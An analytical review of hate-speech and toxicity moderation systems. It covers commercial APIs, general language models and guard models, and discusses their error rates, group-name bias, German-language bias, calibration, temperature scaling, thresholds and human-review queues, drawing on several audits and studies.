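Google's service catches 382 more hateful comments than Perspective but also wrongly flags about 54,000 more acceptable ones. At 20 seconds per flag, a moderator would need 27 hours to check Perspective's flags and 329 hours to check Google's. A site that deleted every comment Google's service flagged would lose more than half of its acceptable comments.

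In these totals, Google's service flags 54,380 more comments than Perspective, so the two must disagree on at least that many, or 54% of all comments posted. In the balanced test itself, they must disagree on at least about 37%.

Results on a real forum could be better or worse than these. For Civil Comments and ToxiGen, Hartmann and colleagues kept only texts on which all the annotators agreed. A real forum also has comments that annotators would disagree about, and services presumably make more mistakes on those.

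Perspective may also have had an advantage on Civil Comments, because Jigsaw published that dataset. Its AUC was 0.972 on Civil Comments, in line with the 0.97 to 0.99 Jigsaw reported from its own tests, but between 0.70 and 0.83 on the other three datasets. On the other hand, Hartmann and colleagues mention in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that the service scored only the first 501 characters of a text, an undocumented limit. Perspective may have missed some longer abusive comments because the abuse came after that point.

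Google's service had an AUC of 0.674 on Civil Comments, which means it often scored acceptable comments higher than hateful ones, so a stricter threshold would not make it accurate.

### Texts that mention a group

The audit's most extreme errors involve particular groups. On ToxiGen, Google's service had a false-positive rate as high as 99% for texts about Jewish people and disabled people. Of the 400 texts about Jewish people, 200 were hateful, but the service flagged 385. It must therefore have flagged at least 185 of the 200 acceptable texts (92.5%), so its flags barely distinguished hateful texts about Jewish people from acceptable ones.

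The choice of categories may explain this. The paper's list for Google's service includes "Religion & belief", "Health", "Finance", "Politics" and "Legal", which are topics, not offences. Hartmann and colleagues took the highest score among the categories they had matched to each dataset, but the paper doesn't specify which of Google's categories those were. If they included the topics, an ordinary sentence about Jewish people would score high for religion, and one about disabled people would score high for health.

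The words that contributed most to the service's false positives include "tax", "weapon", "mormon" and "hindu", which fits this explanation well. However, the auditors report that the false-positive rate stayed high across the several configurations they tried. A customer who used only the categories for toxic, insulting and derogatory text might still see much better results, which would be worth testing before attributing the errors to the model.

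#### Swapping one group for another

Some datasets may contain harder texts about one group than about another. To rule this out, Hartmann and colleagues replaced only the name of a marginalised group with that of a dominant one, so "Being gay is great" became "Being straight is great". Fasching and Lelkes did much the same with their templates. Using 34 such word pairs, Hartmann and colleagues built 25,738 pairs of short template sentences and 9,190 pairs from HateXplain posts.

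Terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised the score in both sets of sentences and for all five services. The word "gay" raised it by 0.24 on average, enough to take a harmless sentence from 0.30 to 0.54. Amazon's service had the largest differences overall, for terms naming Muslims and Jews, while OpenAI's endpoint appeared the least biased. The audit compared only groups defined by protected characteristics, so this result is consistent with the large gap Fasching and Lelkes found between the endpoint's scores for Christians and "woke people". The differences were mostly larger for acceptable sentences than for hateful ones, whose scores were already close to 1 and had little room to rise.

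For Latino and Asian people the effect was small or even reversed. But a small difference between two groups can mean that both names raise the score, and the word "white" seems to raise scores too. The five services gave "Being Asian is fun" an average of 0.21 and the comparison sentence, "Being White is fun", 0.33, but they gave "Being Male is fun" only 0.18. The test also provides little evidence about disabled people, who are absent from the templates and appear in only 31 of the HateXplain pairs.

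The auditors were puzzled that Google's service did badly on texts about Muslims even though replacing "Christian" with "Muslim" made little difference to its scores. This would be expected if the service was partly scoring religion as a topic, since both words name a religion.

#### Finding the words behind an error

The swap test shows that a group's name can change a score, but not whether the name caused a particular mistake. To investigate that, Hartmann and colleagues used SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which divides a score among the words of a text using a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players. The method starts with all the words hidden, reveals them one at a time, and records how much the score changes when each word appears. A word's share is the average change it produces over every possible order.

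Take an invented headline, "Gay wedding", with these scores:

- both words hidden: 0.10
- only "gay" visible: 0.60
- only "wedding" visible: 0.05
- both visible: 0.50

If "gay" is added first, it raises the score by 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50. If it is added second, it raises the score by 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45. Its share is the average, 0.475. The same calculation gives "wedding" a share of −0.075, and the two shares add up to 0.40, the full rise from 0.10 to 0.50. The number of possible orders grows so fast with the length of the text that auditors have to approximate the shares in practice. Even with approximation, the auditors needed over a million queries, and they limited the analysis to texts from ToxiGen and HateXplain that the services had misclassified.

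Among the false positives, the words that raised the score most were often names of groups. For OpenAI's endpoint on ToxiGen, the top five were "gay", "kill", "chinese", "muslim" and "christians". For Google's service, 26 of the top 50 word clusters named a group. Among the misses, cheerful or harmless words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" lowered the scores of sentences whose hate was only implied.

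An analysis of errors alone can't show how often the services correctly allowed acceptable sentences containing "gay" or "muslim". The swap test partly addresses this limitation because it includes sentences whether or not the services classified them correctly. Together, the two tests are good evidence that the services relied too heavily on group names.

Two of the auditors also read 928 false positives and 1,086 misses and assigned each a likely cause. The shares below are the lowest and highest among the five services.

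| Type of error | Likely cause | Share of that service's errors |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | Factual description of a hateful topic or event | 9–35% |
| False positive | Neutral mention of a marginalised group | 6–27% |
| False positive | Slur in a harmless context | 5–23% |
| False positive | Counter-speech | 6–9% |
| False positive | Reclaimed slur | 0–10% |
| False positive | Dialect, such as African American English | 1–7% |
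| Miss | Implicit hate speech | 19–28% |
| Miss | Hate that resembles a neutral description | 15–22% |
| Miss | Unfamiliar name for the target group | 8–15% |
| Miss | Positive words | 4–9% |

Counter-speech, which quotes or answers hate in order to oppose it, makes up under a tenth of the false positives. That share could be small even if a service flagged every counter-speech text, as long as few of the acceptable texts were counter-speech. The paper doesn't give the number of counter-speech texts that each service left unflagged, so the error rate for counter-speech can't be calculated. The same number is missing for reclaimed slurs, which made up 0% of Perspective's false positives.

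The coders saw each word's SHAP contribution while they worked, and they attributed a false positive to a neutral mention of a group if the group's name was the only word highlighted. The reported share of such errors therefore depends partly on SHAP being accurate.

### German

Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023), in *Toxic Bias*, looked for a similar problem between languages. In September 2022 they ran 2.67 million tweets from 11 European countries through Perspective. The median toxicity score was 0.075 for tweets from Germany, Austria and Switzerland and 0.023 for those from the other countries.

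Nogara and colleagues machine-translated German tweets about Covid-19 vaccines into English, and the median toxicity score fell from 0.132 to 0.012. Italian tweets kept almost the same scores when translated into English, which suggests that the drop wasn't just the translation software softening insults. Translating Italian tweets into both German and English also produced a similar gap between the two languages, which is hard to explain if the original German tweets were simply more abusive.

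Ten values, matching to eight decimal places, accounted for more than 10% of the German scores, while in other languages no single value was common. This looks like a fault in the model. Nogara and colleagues checked whether umlauts or particular words were responsible and found no evidence for either.

At a threshold of 0.7, a platform would have removed ten times as many tweets from a sample of 10,000 in the original German as in English translation. A Swiss newspaper that used the same threshold for German and Italian comments would in effect have applied a stricter rule to its German-speaking readers. English text can also get the higher score. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, by Hartmann and colleagues, cites an earlier test in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97.

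Nobody labelled the German tweets, so these results aren't false-positive rates, and the English scores could in principle be too low. A check on Wikipedia makes that less likely. Nogara and colleagues scored the summaries of 12,279 pages that exist in both languages, and the German ones scored higher, although encyclopaedia summaries are unlikely to be rude in either language. Nearly all the scores were low, however, so the check is stronger evidence of a bias than of the tenfold difference in removals.

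In *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators*, Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider (2024) present GAHD, a dataset of 10,996 human-labelled German texts, built by looking for texts that a German hate-speech classifier would misclassify. They also tested commercial APIs and language models of the time on it. The APIs generally performed poorly, and only GPT-4 had an F1 above 80%. Because the texts were chosen for their difficulty, the results don't show how often an API would make mistakes on a German newspaper's comments, and all the systems tested are now old.

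One step in building GAHD shows how most of a classifier's flags can be wrong when hate speech is rare. From a million sentences in German newspapers, the classifier flagged 8,056, or 0.8%. Annotators checked 3,227 of these, starting with those about which the classifier was most confident. The final dataset labels only 48 of them as hate speech, so about 98.5% of the checked flags were wrong.

### When people dispute the labels

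Every error rate so far assumes that the human label is right, but the auditors often disagreed with it. When they re-read the false positives, they judged that 13% of Perspective's and 10% of OpenAI's were hateful, compared with 2% or 3% for the other three services. They also judged that between 7% and 12% of each service's misses weren't hateful. They marked a further 9% to 18% of cases as unsure, because they couldn't decide whether the text was hateful, needed more context or couldn't tell why the service had failed.

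This is a serious weakness, but even if every unsure case were decided in the service's favour, the auditors would still count at least 70% of each service's false positives and misses as mistakes. Disputed labels matter more when two services have similar results, such as Amazon and OpenAI on ToxiGen, where changing a small number of labels could reverse their order.

Another limitation is that the auditors re-read only the texts where the service and the label disagreed. If annotators had wrongly labelled an acceptable text as hateful and a service flagged it, the audit counted the flag as correct. Re-reading a sample of these apparent successes would show how common such errors are.

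The audit's two coders agreed moderately on what caused the errors, choosing from a list of about ten causes. On a part of the sample that both coded separately, Cohen's kappa was 0.61 for the false positives and 0.59 for the misses. They had already coded two batches and discussed their differences, and the calculation excludes any text that either marked as unsure. Because the figures measure agreement on causes, they don't directly show how well people agree on what is hateful. Only one person coded each text in the last 70% of the sample.

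Annotators can agree much more closely than this if the rules are detailed and the texts are clear. In the first round of work on GAHD, kappa was 0.83, and it was higher still in later rounds. Goldzycher and colleagues had trained their annotators and asked them to avoid borderline cases. There were still 208 disagreements in the first round, and many of them came from gaps in the rules:

- Are migrants from the United States or France a protected group? The revised rules protect only migrant groups with a history of marginalisation or discrimination in German-speaking countries.
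- Is a quotation of hate speech hateful if the writer gives no opinion of it? Annotators now had to include a hint of the writer's attitude.
- What about a call for violence that names no target? It counts only if the wording suggests a marginalised group.

A platform could reasonably define hate speech differently from GAHD, and a service that followed the platform's definition would then be marked wrong on GAHD. For example, GAHD's definition protects poor people, while many others do not. Perspective's training labels had a related problem. Jigsaw's public definition requires a toxic comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but according to Hartmann and colleagues (2026), the instructions let annotators apply the label if either condition was met. The model therefore learned a broader rule than the one published for customers.

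Label errors distort audit results most where hate is rare. On the forum with 100,000 comments, suppose annotators labelled every comment and 1% of the 98,000 they marked acceptable were actually hateful. That would be 980 hateful comments, nearly half as many as the 2,000 they had found. Perspective's 3,234 apparent false positives could include some of these, so the true share of correct flags could be well above a third. To measure that share precisely on a real forum, an auditor needs labels that are more accurate than the service being tested, and borderline comments may have no single right label.

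### Replaced services and their successors

Most of the audit's figures describe products that have changed or are about to shut down. Jigsaw is closing Perspective and offers its customers no direct help moving to another tool. The paper lists OpenAI's model as text-moderation-001, but the company's current endpoint uses omni-moderation. Microsoft has replaced Content Moderator with Azure AI Content Safety, which rates severity from 0 to 7.

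Google's service ran on PaLM 2, a language model that predates Gemini, and Amazon disclosed neither a version nor a date for its model. A customer in 2026 can't assume that the 2024 error rates still apply, even if both services have kept their names. The audit is a poor guide to which service to buy now, but it remains good evidence that commercial services can differ greatly on the same labelled text.

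Nobody appears to have repeated the five-service comparison on the replacements. Chance and Chang's study of reclaimed slurs tests OpenAI's newer endpoint, but on only 300 posts. *Safety-Flag* (2026) found that guard models, one alternative, raise fewer false alarms than general language models but can miss more harmful content outside the categories they were built for.

Buyers of newer commercial services may have little evidence beyond the seller's own tests. *SITO* (2026) is a commissioned audit of Tuteliq, an API that screens messages for fraud and for threats to children. Before the audit, the company's published model card described a different version of the model, tested mostly on texts written under the same direction as its training data. The company acknowledged in the card that none of the figures came from a third party and that the false-positive rate on harmless text was unknown.

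Perspective's record looks bad partly because Jigsaw published enough about the service for others to examine it. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann and colleagues warn against concluding that it was worse than closed competitors, for which no comparable evidence exists. Between May and August 2026, they also saved its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, including Civil Comments. Auditors can run the same texts through a newer service and compare its verdicts with Perspective's, even after Perspective has shut down.

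## Confidence scores and thresholds in language models and guard models

Perspective missed three quarters of the hateful texts in ToxiGen even though it ranked the texts well, and Hartmann and colleagues suspected that thresholds partly caused such errors. To pick a better threshold, a customer needs to know what a score of 0.7 or 0.9 means for that system. This is difficult with language models because they often give wrong verdicts with very high confidence.

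### Calibration

A system is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Confidence here means the probability the system assigns to the answer it chose. If it assigns a text a 10% probability of being hateful, its verdict is "not hateful" with 90% confidence.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. An auditor sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence, compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct verdicts, and averages the gaps:

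ECE = Σ (*n*_b / *N*) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here *n*_b is the number of verdicts in bin *b* and *N* is the total, so fuller bins count for more. An invented example with 1,000 verdicts:

| Confidence | Verdicts | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 100 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 200 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 700 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.119 |

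The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.139. The system's average confidence is 87.4% and its accuracy is 73.5%, a gap of 13.9 points. This gap matches the ECE because no bin is underconfident. If some bins were, the gaps would partly cancel in the overall averages but not in the ECE.

A system with a low expected calibration error (ECE) can still moderate badly. On a forum where 2% of posts are hateful, a program that approves every post with 98% confidence has an ECE of zero but misses all the hateful posts.

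Calibration also depends on the mix of texts. Suppose a system is perfectly calibrated on a test where half the texts are hateful. Hateful texts then outnumber acceptable ones by four to one among those that score 0.8. On a forum where only 2% of posts are hateful, the odds for the same score are 4 × 2/98, or about 0.08, so only 7.5% of the posts that score 0.8 are hateful.

This helps to explain a disagreement about Perspective. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a study of toxic text produced by language models, treats Perspective's score as a probability because Jigsaw had calibrated the model, and counts anything above 0.5 as toxic. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann and colleagues argue that the score matches no real-world quantity, including the share of readers who would object, which is Jigsaw's own explanation of it. They point out that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset that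 was half toxic. A score that is a fair probability on such a dataset could be much too high for an ordinary comment section.

### Token probabilities and stated confidence

One way to get a confidence score from a language model is to calculate it from the token probabilities. If a prompt offers the answers (A) flag and (B) do not flag, and the model gives A a probability of 0.60 and B 0.20, with the rest spread over other tokens, the score for flagging is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. Researchers do the same calculation for guard models with the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe".

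The other way is to ask the model to write a number, for example from 1 to 10. This works with any model, including those whose companies hide the token probabilities. OpenAI's API hides them for gpt-5.4-mini, a reasoning model.

Both kinds of confidence tend to be too high. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) reports that the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant harms its calibration. The models were also up to 26% more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that overconfidence grew as tasks became harder, so it may be worse on borderline posts.

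Choosing a more accurate model does not necessarily give better-calibrated confidence scores. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the stated confidence of 15 leading models, and the most accurate was not the best calibrated.

### Thirteen models on the same items

Yibo Hu's *Safety-Flag*, from July 2026, tests both kinds of confidence on moderation. Hu took about 200 items from each of seven published benchmarks, roughly half of them harmful, and asked every model the same question about each item: flag it or not? The six general models are small enough for many organisations to run themselves:

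| Model | Accuracy | False positives | Misses | ECE, token probabilities | ECE, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86.4% | 18.6% | 8.7% | 0.126 | 0.088 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 82.7% | 27.2% | 7.5% | 0.168 | 0.105 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.5% | 15.1% | 26.1% | 0.195 | 0.086 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.5% | 40.3% | 10.2% | 0.197 | 0.166 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 67.8% | 9.8% | 54.1% | 0.127 | 0.040 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.6% | 84.8% | 7.7% | 0.368 | 0.189 |

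Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items, including a remark that coming out to one's parents was hard but freeing. OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of the harmful ones, including "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools". Their flagging rates differ by 75 percentage points on harmless items and 46 on harmful ones, so the two models must have given opposite verdicts on at least 61% of all items.

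On ToxiGen, the benchmark closest to the hate speech in the API audit, OLMo missed 72% of the hateful statements and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, almost the same rates as Perspective's. Hu did not test whether a threshold other than 0.5 would have given OLMo or Llama a better balance of errors.

The six models averaged 94% confidence and 74% accuracy. The 94% must come from the token probabilities, although a figure in the paper describes it as what the models "say". Stated confidence averaged at most about 85%, because its ECE averages only 0.11 and the gap between average confidence and accuracy can't exceed the ECE. Stated confidence was better calibrated than the token probabilities for all six models, though still too high for most of them if the usual pattern holds.

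OLMo has almost the lowest overall ECE for token probabilities but by far the highest miss rate. Its ECE is 0.063 on harmless items and 0.310 on harmful ones, while Llama's is 0.730 on harmless items and 0.030 on harmful ones. Each model is badly overconfident on the type of item it usually gets wrong, a pattern the overall ECE doesn't show.

The token probabilities also partly reflect a bias toward one of the letters. When Hu swapped the letters for "flag" and "do not flag", OLMo's false-positive rate on the Ethics benchmark rose from 3% to 73%, and its miss rate fell from 80% to 2%. The same swap lowered Llama's false-positive rate on XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that sound dangerous, from 97% to 33%. Testing both letter assignments is a useful check before trusting scores read from token probabilities.

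Three models that Hu left out of the ranking made both kinds of error at more moderate rates. The false-positive and miss rates were 9.7% and 19.4% for gpt-5.4-mini, and 5.7% and 24.9% for gpt-4.1-mini. The third model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, is a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to reason before it answers. Its false-positive rate was 16.5%, compared with 84.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, so Llama's extreme result comes from how its developer trained it, not from its size.

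These results come from small and mostly old models, so they are a poor guide to how often the best models of late 2026 make mistakes. The items also mix very different problems. Many are requests to chatbots or chatbots' replies, and the Ethics items are descriptions of immoral acts that a newspaper might print. Hu dropped the ToxiGen statements that people had rated 3 out of 5 for toxicity, so the middling cases are missing. All seven benchmarks are public, so some of the models may have been trained on the items, which would inflate their results.

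### Guard models

Hu gave the same items, without the Ethics benchmark, to four guard models:

| Model | False positives | Misses | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% | 0.155 |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% | 0.092 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 0.178 |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% | 0.076 |
| Average of the six general models | 32.9% | 18.2% | 0.205 |

All four guard models beat the general models' average on false positives and calibration, but Llama-3.1-8B accounts for much of that average. Without it, the general models' average false-positive rate falls to about 23%. OLMo and Qwen2.5-7B both have lower false-positive rates than Aegis. WildGuard and Aegis also had an advantage because their training data overlaps with the benchmarks of the same names.

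Llama Guard 3's false-positive rate was similar on Hu's items and in Meta's own test, but its miss rate was five times as high on Hu's items. Some misses reflect differences in policy. ShieldGemma, for example, missed most of the harmful items in BeaverTails, but its rules cover only four types of harm, and BeaverTails covers many more. A platform that compares guard models only by false-positive rate could easily choose one that misses half of what the platform wants to catch.

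In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guard models on twelve benchmarks and found the same overconfidence. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with a confidence between 90% and 100%. WildGuard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) for judging users' prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest for judging chatbots' responses, at 11.4%. Liu and colleagues left out moderation APIs because the APIs' scores can't simply be read as probabilities.

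The averages hide large differences between benchmarks. WildGuard's ECE was 4.4% on one set of prompts and 33.8% on a set published by OpenAI. The original Llama Guard did comparatively well on OpenAI's set, at 9.0%, but reached 68.1% on another benchmark. A guard model's published ECE is therefore a poor guide to how reliable its confidence scores will be on a customer's own texts.

Liu and colleagues also found that the Llama Guard models classify a chatbot's response partly based on the user's question. When the researchers replaced the responses with a blank space, which is obviously safe, Llama Guard 3 gave "safe" an average probability of 63% when the question was harmless and only 16% when it was harmful.

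Calibration is still a problem in newer guard models. According to *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard is among the best at classifying texts, but it has a high expected calibration error (ECE) and makes many errors with a confidence above 90%. The paper's own model, LLaDA-Guard, had the lowest average ECE in the comparison, at 0.0875.

### Temperature scaling

The standard repair for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which shrinks all of a model's scores towards 0.5 by means of a single number, the temperature *T*. For a score *p*:

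1. Convert the score to log-odds: *z* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).
2. Divide *z* by *T*.
3. Convert back to a probability: *p*′ = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*/*T*)).

With *T* = 6.2, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.68, because its log-odds fall from 4.60 to 0.74 when divided by *T*. A score of 0.01 becomes 0.32, and a score of 0.5 does not change.

Choosing *T* requires texts with human labels. Engineers usually pick the value that minimises the average of −ln(*q*) over these texts, where *q* is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. This penalty is tiny for a confident correct verdict and large for a confident wrong one. Suppose a model is always 99% confident and right three times out of four. Its average penalty is 0.75 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 4.61 = 1.16. The best temperature is 4.2, which lowers every confidence to 75% and the average penalty to 0.56.

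Hu fitted a temperature for each of the six general models on half of the items and measured the ECE on the other half, repeating this with 20 random splits. A temperature above 1 indicates overconfidence, and the best temperatures ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama. The ECE fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Mistral's, for example, went from 0.198 to 0.035.

Temperature scaling makes a score more meaningful but does not make two systems more consistent. Dividing by *T* keeps the texts in the same order and never moves a score across 0.5, so none of the verdicts changed. After scaling, Llama still flags 85% of harmless items, OLMo still misses 54% of harmful ones, and they disagree about exactly the same texts as before.

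Temperature scaling may not improve calibration much on new kinds of text. Hu fitted and tested on the same mix of benchmarks. Liu and colleagues fitted each guard model's temperature on XSTest alone and applied it to the other benchmarks. Llama Guard's ECE fell from 20.5% to 9.4% on XSTest, but its average over all the prompt benchmarks fell only from 28.5% to 26.3%. The ECE of MD-Judge, the best-calibrated model for responses, rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. A platform that wants calibrated scores should therefore label a sample of its own posts.

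Liu and colleagues tried contextual calibration, which needs no labelled data and corrects for a model's bias towards one answer. The method divides the probability a model gives each answer on a real prompt by the probability it gives that answer on a blank one. Llama Guard 3, for example, gives a blank prompt a 90.5% probability of being safe. If it rates a real prompt 80% safe and 20% unsafe, the division gives 0.80 / 0.905 = 0.88 for "safe" and 0.20 / 0.095 = 2.1 for "unsafe", so the verdict switches to unsafe. Unlike temperature scaling, this method can change decisions. It lowered the average ECE on prompts for most of the guard models but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%.

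### Why a threshold can't be copied

A threshold means little on its own, because temperature scaling can change which texts it flags. Suppose two platforms run the same model, but the second has scaled its scores with *T* = 6.2. The first platform flags texts that score at least 0.8. The same texts score at least 0.56 on the second platform. If the second platform also uses a threshold of 0.8, it will flag only texts that score above 0.9998 on the first, even though both platforms rank all texts in the same order.

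Real systems differ in more than their temperature. Fasching and Lelkes recovered default thresholds of about 0.40 for OpenAI's endpoint and 0.629 for Mistral's, so a hate score of 0.5 would be flagged by OpenAI's endpoint but not by Mistral's. A conversion table between systems' scores would not fix this. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.72 on tweets between Perspective's toxicity scores and the highest category score from OpenAI's endpoint. The best linear conversion would therefore account for only about half of the variation in the scores (0.72² ≈ 0.52).

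Better calibration can make an old threshold useless. OpenAI announced in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (Kivlichan) that its newer model's scores more accurately represent the probability of a violation. In the forum post *Omni-moderation-latest is way too sensitive*, adharbertwork, a customer with custom thresholds, reported that switching to that model raised flags from about 10 a day to about 1,000. This is a single report and the increase may have other causes, but one would expect such an increase if the customer had tuned the thresholds to the old scores.

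Even for a single system, the best threshold depends on the texts and on what counts as a violation. *Sadness, Anger, or Anxiety* (2023) reports that a Perspective threshold of 0.6 best matched the researchers' own labels for replies on Twitter, with 95% accuracy. This result does not show how well 0.6 would work on ToxiGen.

If the scores are calibrated on a platform's own posts, the platform can work out the threshold from the cost of each kind of error. Let *F* be the cost of a false positive and *M* the cost of a miss. For a post with probability *p* of breaking the rule, passing it costs *pM* on average and flagging it costs (1 − *p*)*F*. Flagging is cheaper when

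*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

so a platform that considers a miss four times as bad as a false positive should flag from 0.2 upwards. Two calibrated systems with this threshold would still disagree on some posts. Calibration only requires that a system be right on average over all the posts with a given score, and one system may give 0.1 to a post that another gives 0.6.

The costs also show how poorly a default threshold can suit a real forum. Hu compares models by their expected cost per item,

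*R* = (1 − π) × false-positive rate + π × λ × miss rate

where π is the share of harmful items and λ is the cost of a miss relative to a false positive. When harmful items are rare, OLMo is the cheapest of the general models. At π = 2% and λ = 1, its cost is 0.107. But flagging nothing at all would cost 0.020, an option that Hu's comparison leaves out, and none of the thirteen models does better than that at its default threshold. If a miss is ten times as bad, flagging nothing costs 0.200 and Llama Guard 3 costs 0.116, so moderation becomes worthwhile.

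For some models, moving the threshold hardly helps. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guard model that writes out its reasoning before the verdict. That reasoning makes the verdict almost certain, so 99.8% of the model's scores are practically 0 or 1. With false positives limited to 1%, the model caught only about a tenth as much harmful content as before. A guard model that gave only a label had an ECE of 4.3%, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5%. Reasoning does not always worsen calibration, however. In Hu's test, R1-Distill-Llama-8B had a much lower ECE than the model it came from.

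### Sending uncertain verdicts to people

OpenAI's developer guide, *Moderation*, suggests using flags for a first decision and scores for human-review queues, so that people check the verdicts the system is least sure of. This works only if wrong verdicts tend to have lower confidence than correct ones. Calibration alone doesn't guarantee this, and temperature scaling can't help because it doesn't change how the verdicts rank by confidence.

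Hu measured the error rate among the verdicts that remain automated after people take over the least confident ones. From those rates, one can calculate how many errors would be left per 1,000 items if the reviewers never made a mistake:

| Model | No review | 20% reviewed | 50% reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 136 | 58 | 22 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 173 | 101 | 42 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 205 | 110 | 42 |
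| Mistral-7B | 255 | 167 | 60 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 322 | 232 | 124 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 464 | 346 | 166 |

If people reviewed a fifth of the items, they would catch 57% of Qwen2.5-32B's errors but only 28% of OLMo's. Reviewing a random fifth would catch 20%. OLMo passes many harmful items with high confidence, so reviewers never see them. Review therefore helps the better models most, and a platform with a weak model can't rely on reviewers to make up for the model's errors. Reviewing half of all posts, as in the last column, isn't feasible for a large platform, and real reviewers also make mistakes.

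Token probabilities ranked the errors better than stated confidence did for all six models. One likely reason is that stated confidence used a scale from 1 to 10, which produces many ties. Stated confidence was better calibrated, however. Asking the same model five times and measuring how often its answers matched worked worst.

Stated confidence can still be useful for some newer models. Wang and Song asked their four models for a confidence between 0 and 1. The AUC for ranking correct verdicts above wrong ones by this confidence was 0.925 for GLM and 0.904 for DeepSeek, but only 0.778 for MiniMax. MiniMax gave a confidence of at least 0.9 for 84% of its errors, so a review queue for verdicts below 0.9 would miss most of its mistakes. The models' average confidence in their errors also did not differ systematically between target groups, so such a queue would not specifically catch the hateful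 sentences about women that Hy4 and DeepSeek tended to miss.

In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a simple second model to predict whether a language model's verdict is wrong. It combined token probabilities, the language model's stated confidence, and two extra answers the language model could give, one for inconclusive evidence and one for an inconclusive definition. They tested it on about 900 text judgements by GPT-4o mini, 150 of them wrong. The second model sent 148 judgements to human reviewers, fewer than half the 339 sent by a rule based on token probability alone. The published F1 scores imply that about 105 of the 148 were real errors, compared with about 119 of the 339.

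The savings look overstated, however. The paper reports a cost of $38 with the second model and $127 with no review, but its formula counts the benefit of catching an error twice. It doesn't charge for an error that people catch, which is correct, but then it also subtracts the cost of that error from the total. Bachar and colleagues assume that a review costs about 0.64 times as much as an error. Measured in errors and counting each one once, the costs are:

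- no review: 150
- second model: 45 + 0.64 × 148 ≈ 140
- token probability alone: 31 + 0.64 × 339 ≈ 248

At that price, the second model saves about 7%, and the simple rule is much worse than no review. Thresholds tuned to the corrected formula might do better. If an error costs as much as ten reviews, both methods cut the total cost by more than half, and the difference between them is small. The amount a platform should spend on choosing the right posts for review therefore depends mostly on how expensive its mistakes are.

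Bachar and colleagues send the two kinds of inconclusive answer to different people. Posts that lack evidence, such as a video without a transcript, go to senior reviewers. Posts that the policy's definition doesn't settle point to a gap in the policy, and these are used to revise the rules or retrain the model.

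## How often two systems agree on the same text

Error rates give only a minimum for how often two systems disagree. Two systems that each miss 20% of the hateful posts in a test could miss the same posts or entirely different ones. Measuring how often they disagree requires running both on the same texts and comparing their verdicts one by one, as several studies from 2026 do.

### Bluesky posts under one policy

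*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) uses 4,000 posts from Bluesky, a social network that makes its posts and moderation labels public. Many of the posts contain images as well as text. The sample has 1,000 random posts, 1,000 that Bluesky had moderated, 1,000 unmoderated posts that closely resemble the moderated ones, and 1,000 from verified organisations. Two of the researchers labelled every post using Bluesky's definitions and agreed with a kappa of 0.813.

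The study compares two ways of telling a model what to flag. In one, instruction-driven moderation, the model reads the policy, which consists of label definitions (for "rude", "intolerance" and "threat", among others), the community guidelines, and detailed rules on what each label covers. Majumdar and colleagues reconstructed the detailed rules from other documents because Bluesky doesn't publish the ones its human moderators follow.

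In example-driven moderation, the model reads only the short definitions, ten of Bluesky's past decisions for each label, and ten safe posts. The most typical posts for each label worked best as examples. Using the past posts most similar to the one under review raised the average false-positive rate on random posts from 13.6% to 28.7%, and about half of the extra errors were acceptable posts that models labeled rude.

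These are the results on the random posts:

| System | Guidance | Flagged | Precision | Misses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Instructions | 2.9% | 0.55 | 33% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Examples | 3.0% | 0.53 | 33% | 98% |
| Gemma 4 | Instructions | 3.8% | 0.42 | 33% | 97% |
| Gemma 4 | Examples | 7.1% | 0.31 | 8% | 95% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Instructions | 4.6% | 0.31 | 42% | 96% |
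| GPT-5.6 Terra | Examples | 7.8% | 0.27 | 12% | 94% |
| Qwen 3.5 | Instructions | 3.4% | 0.44 | 38% | 97% |
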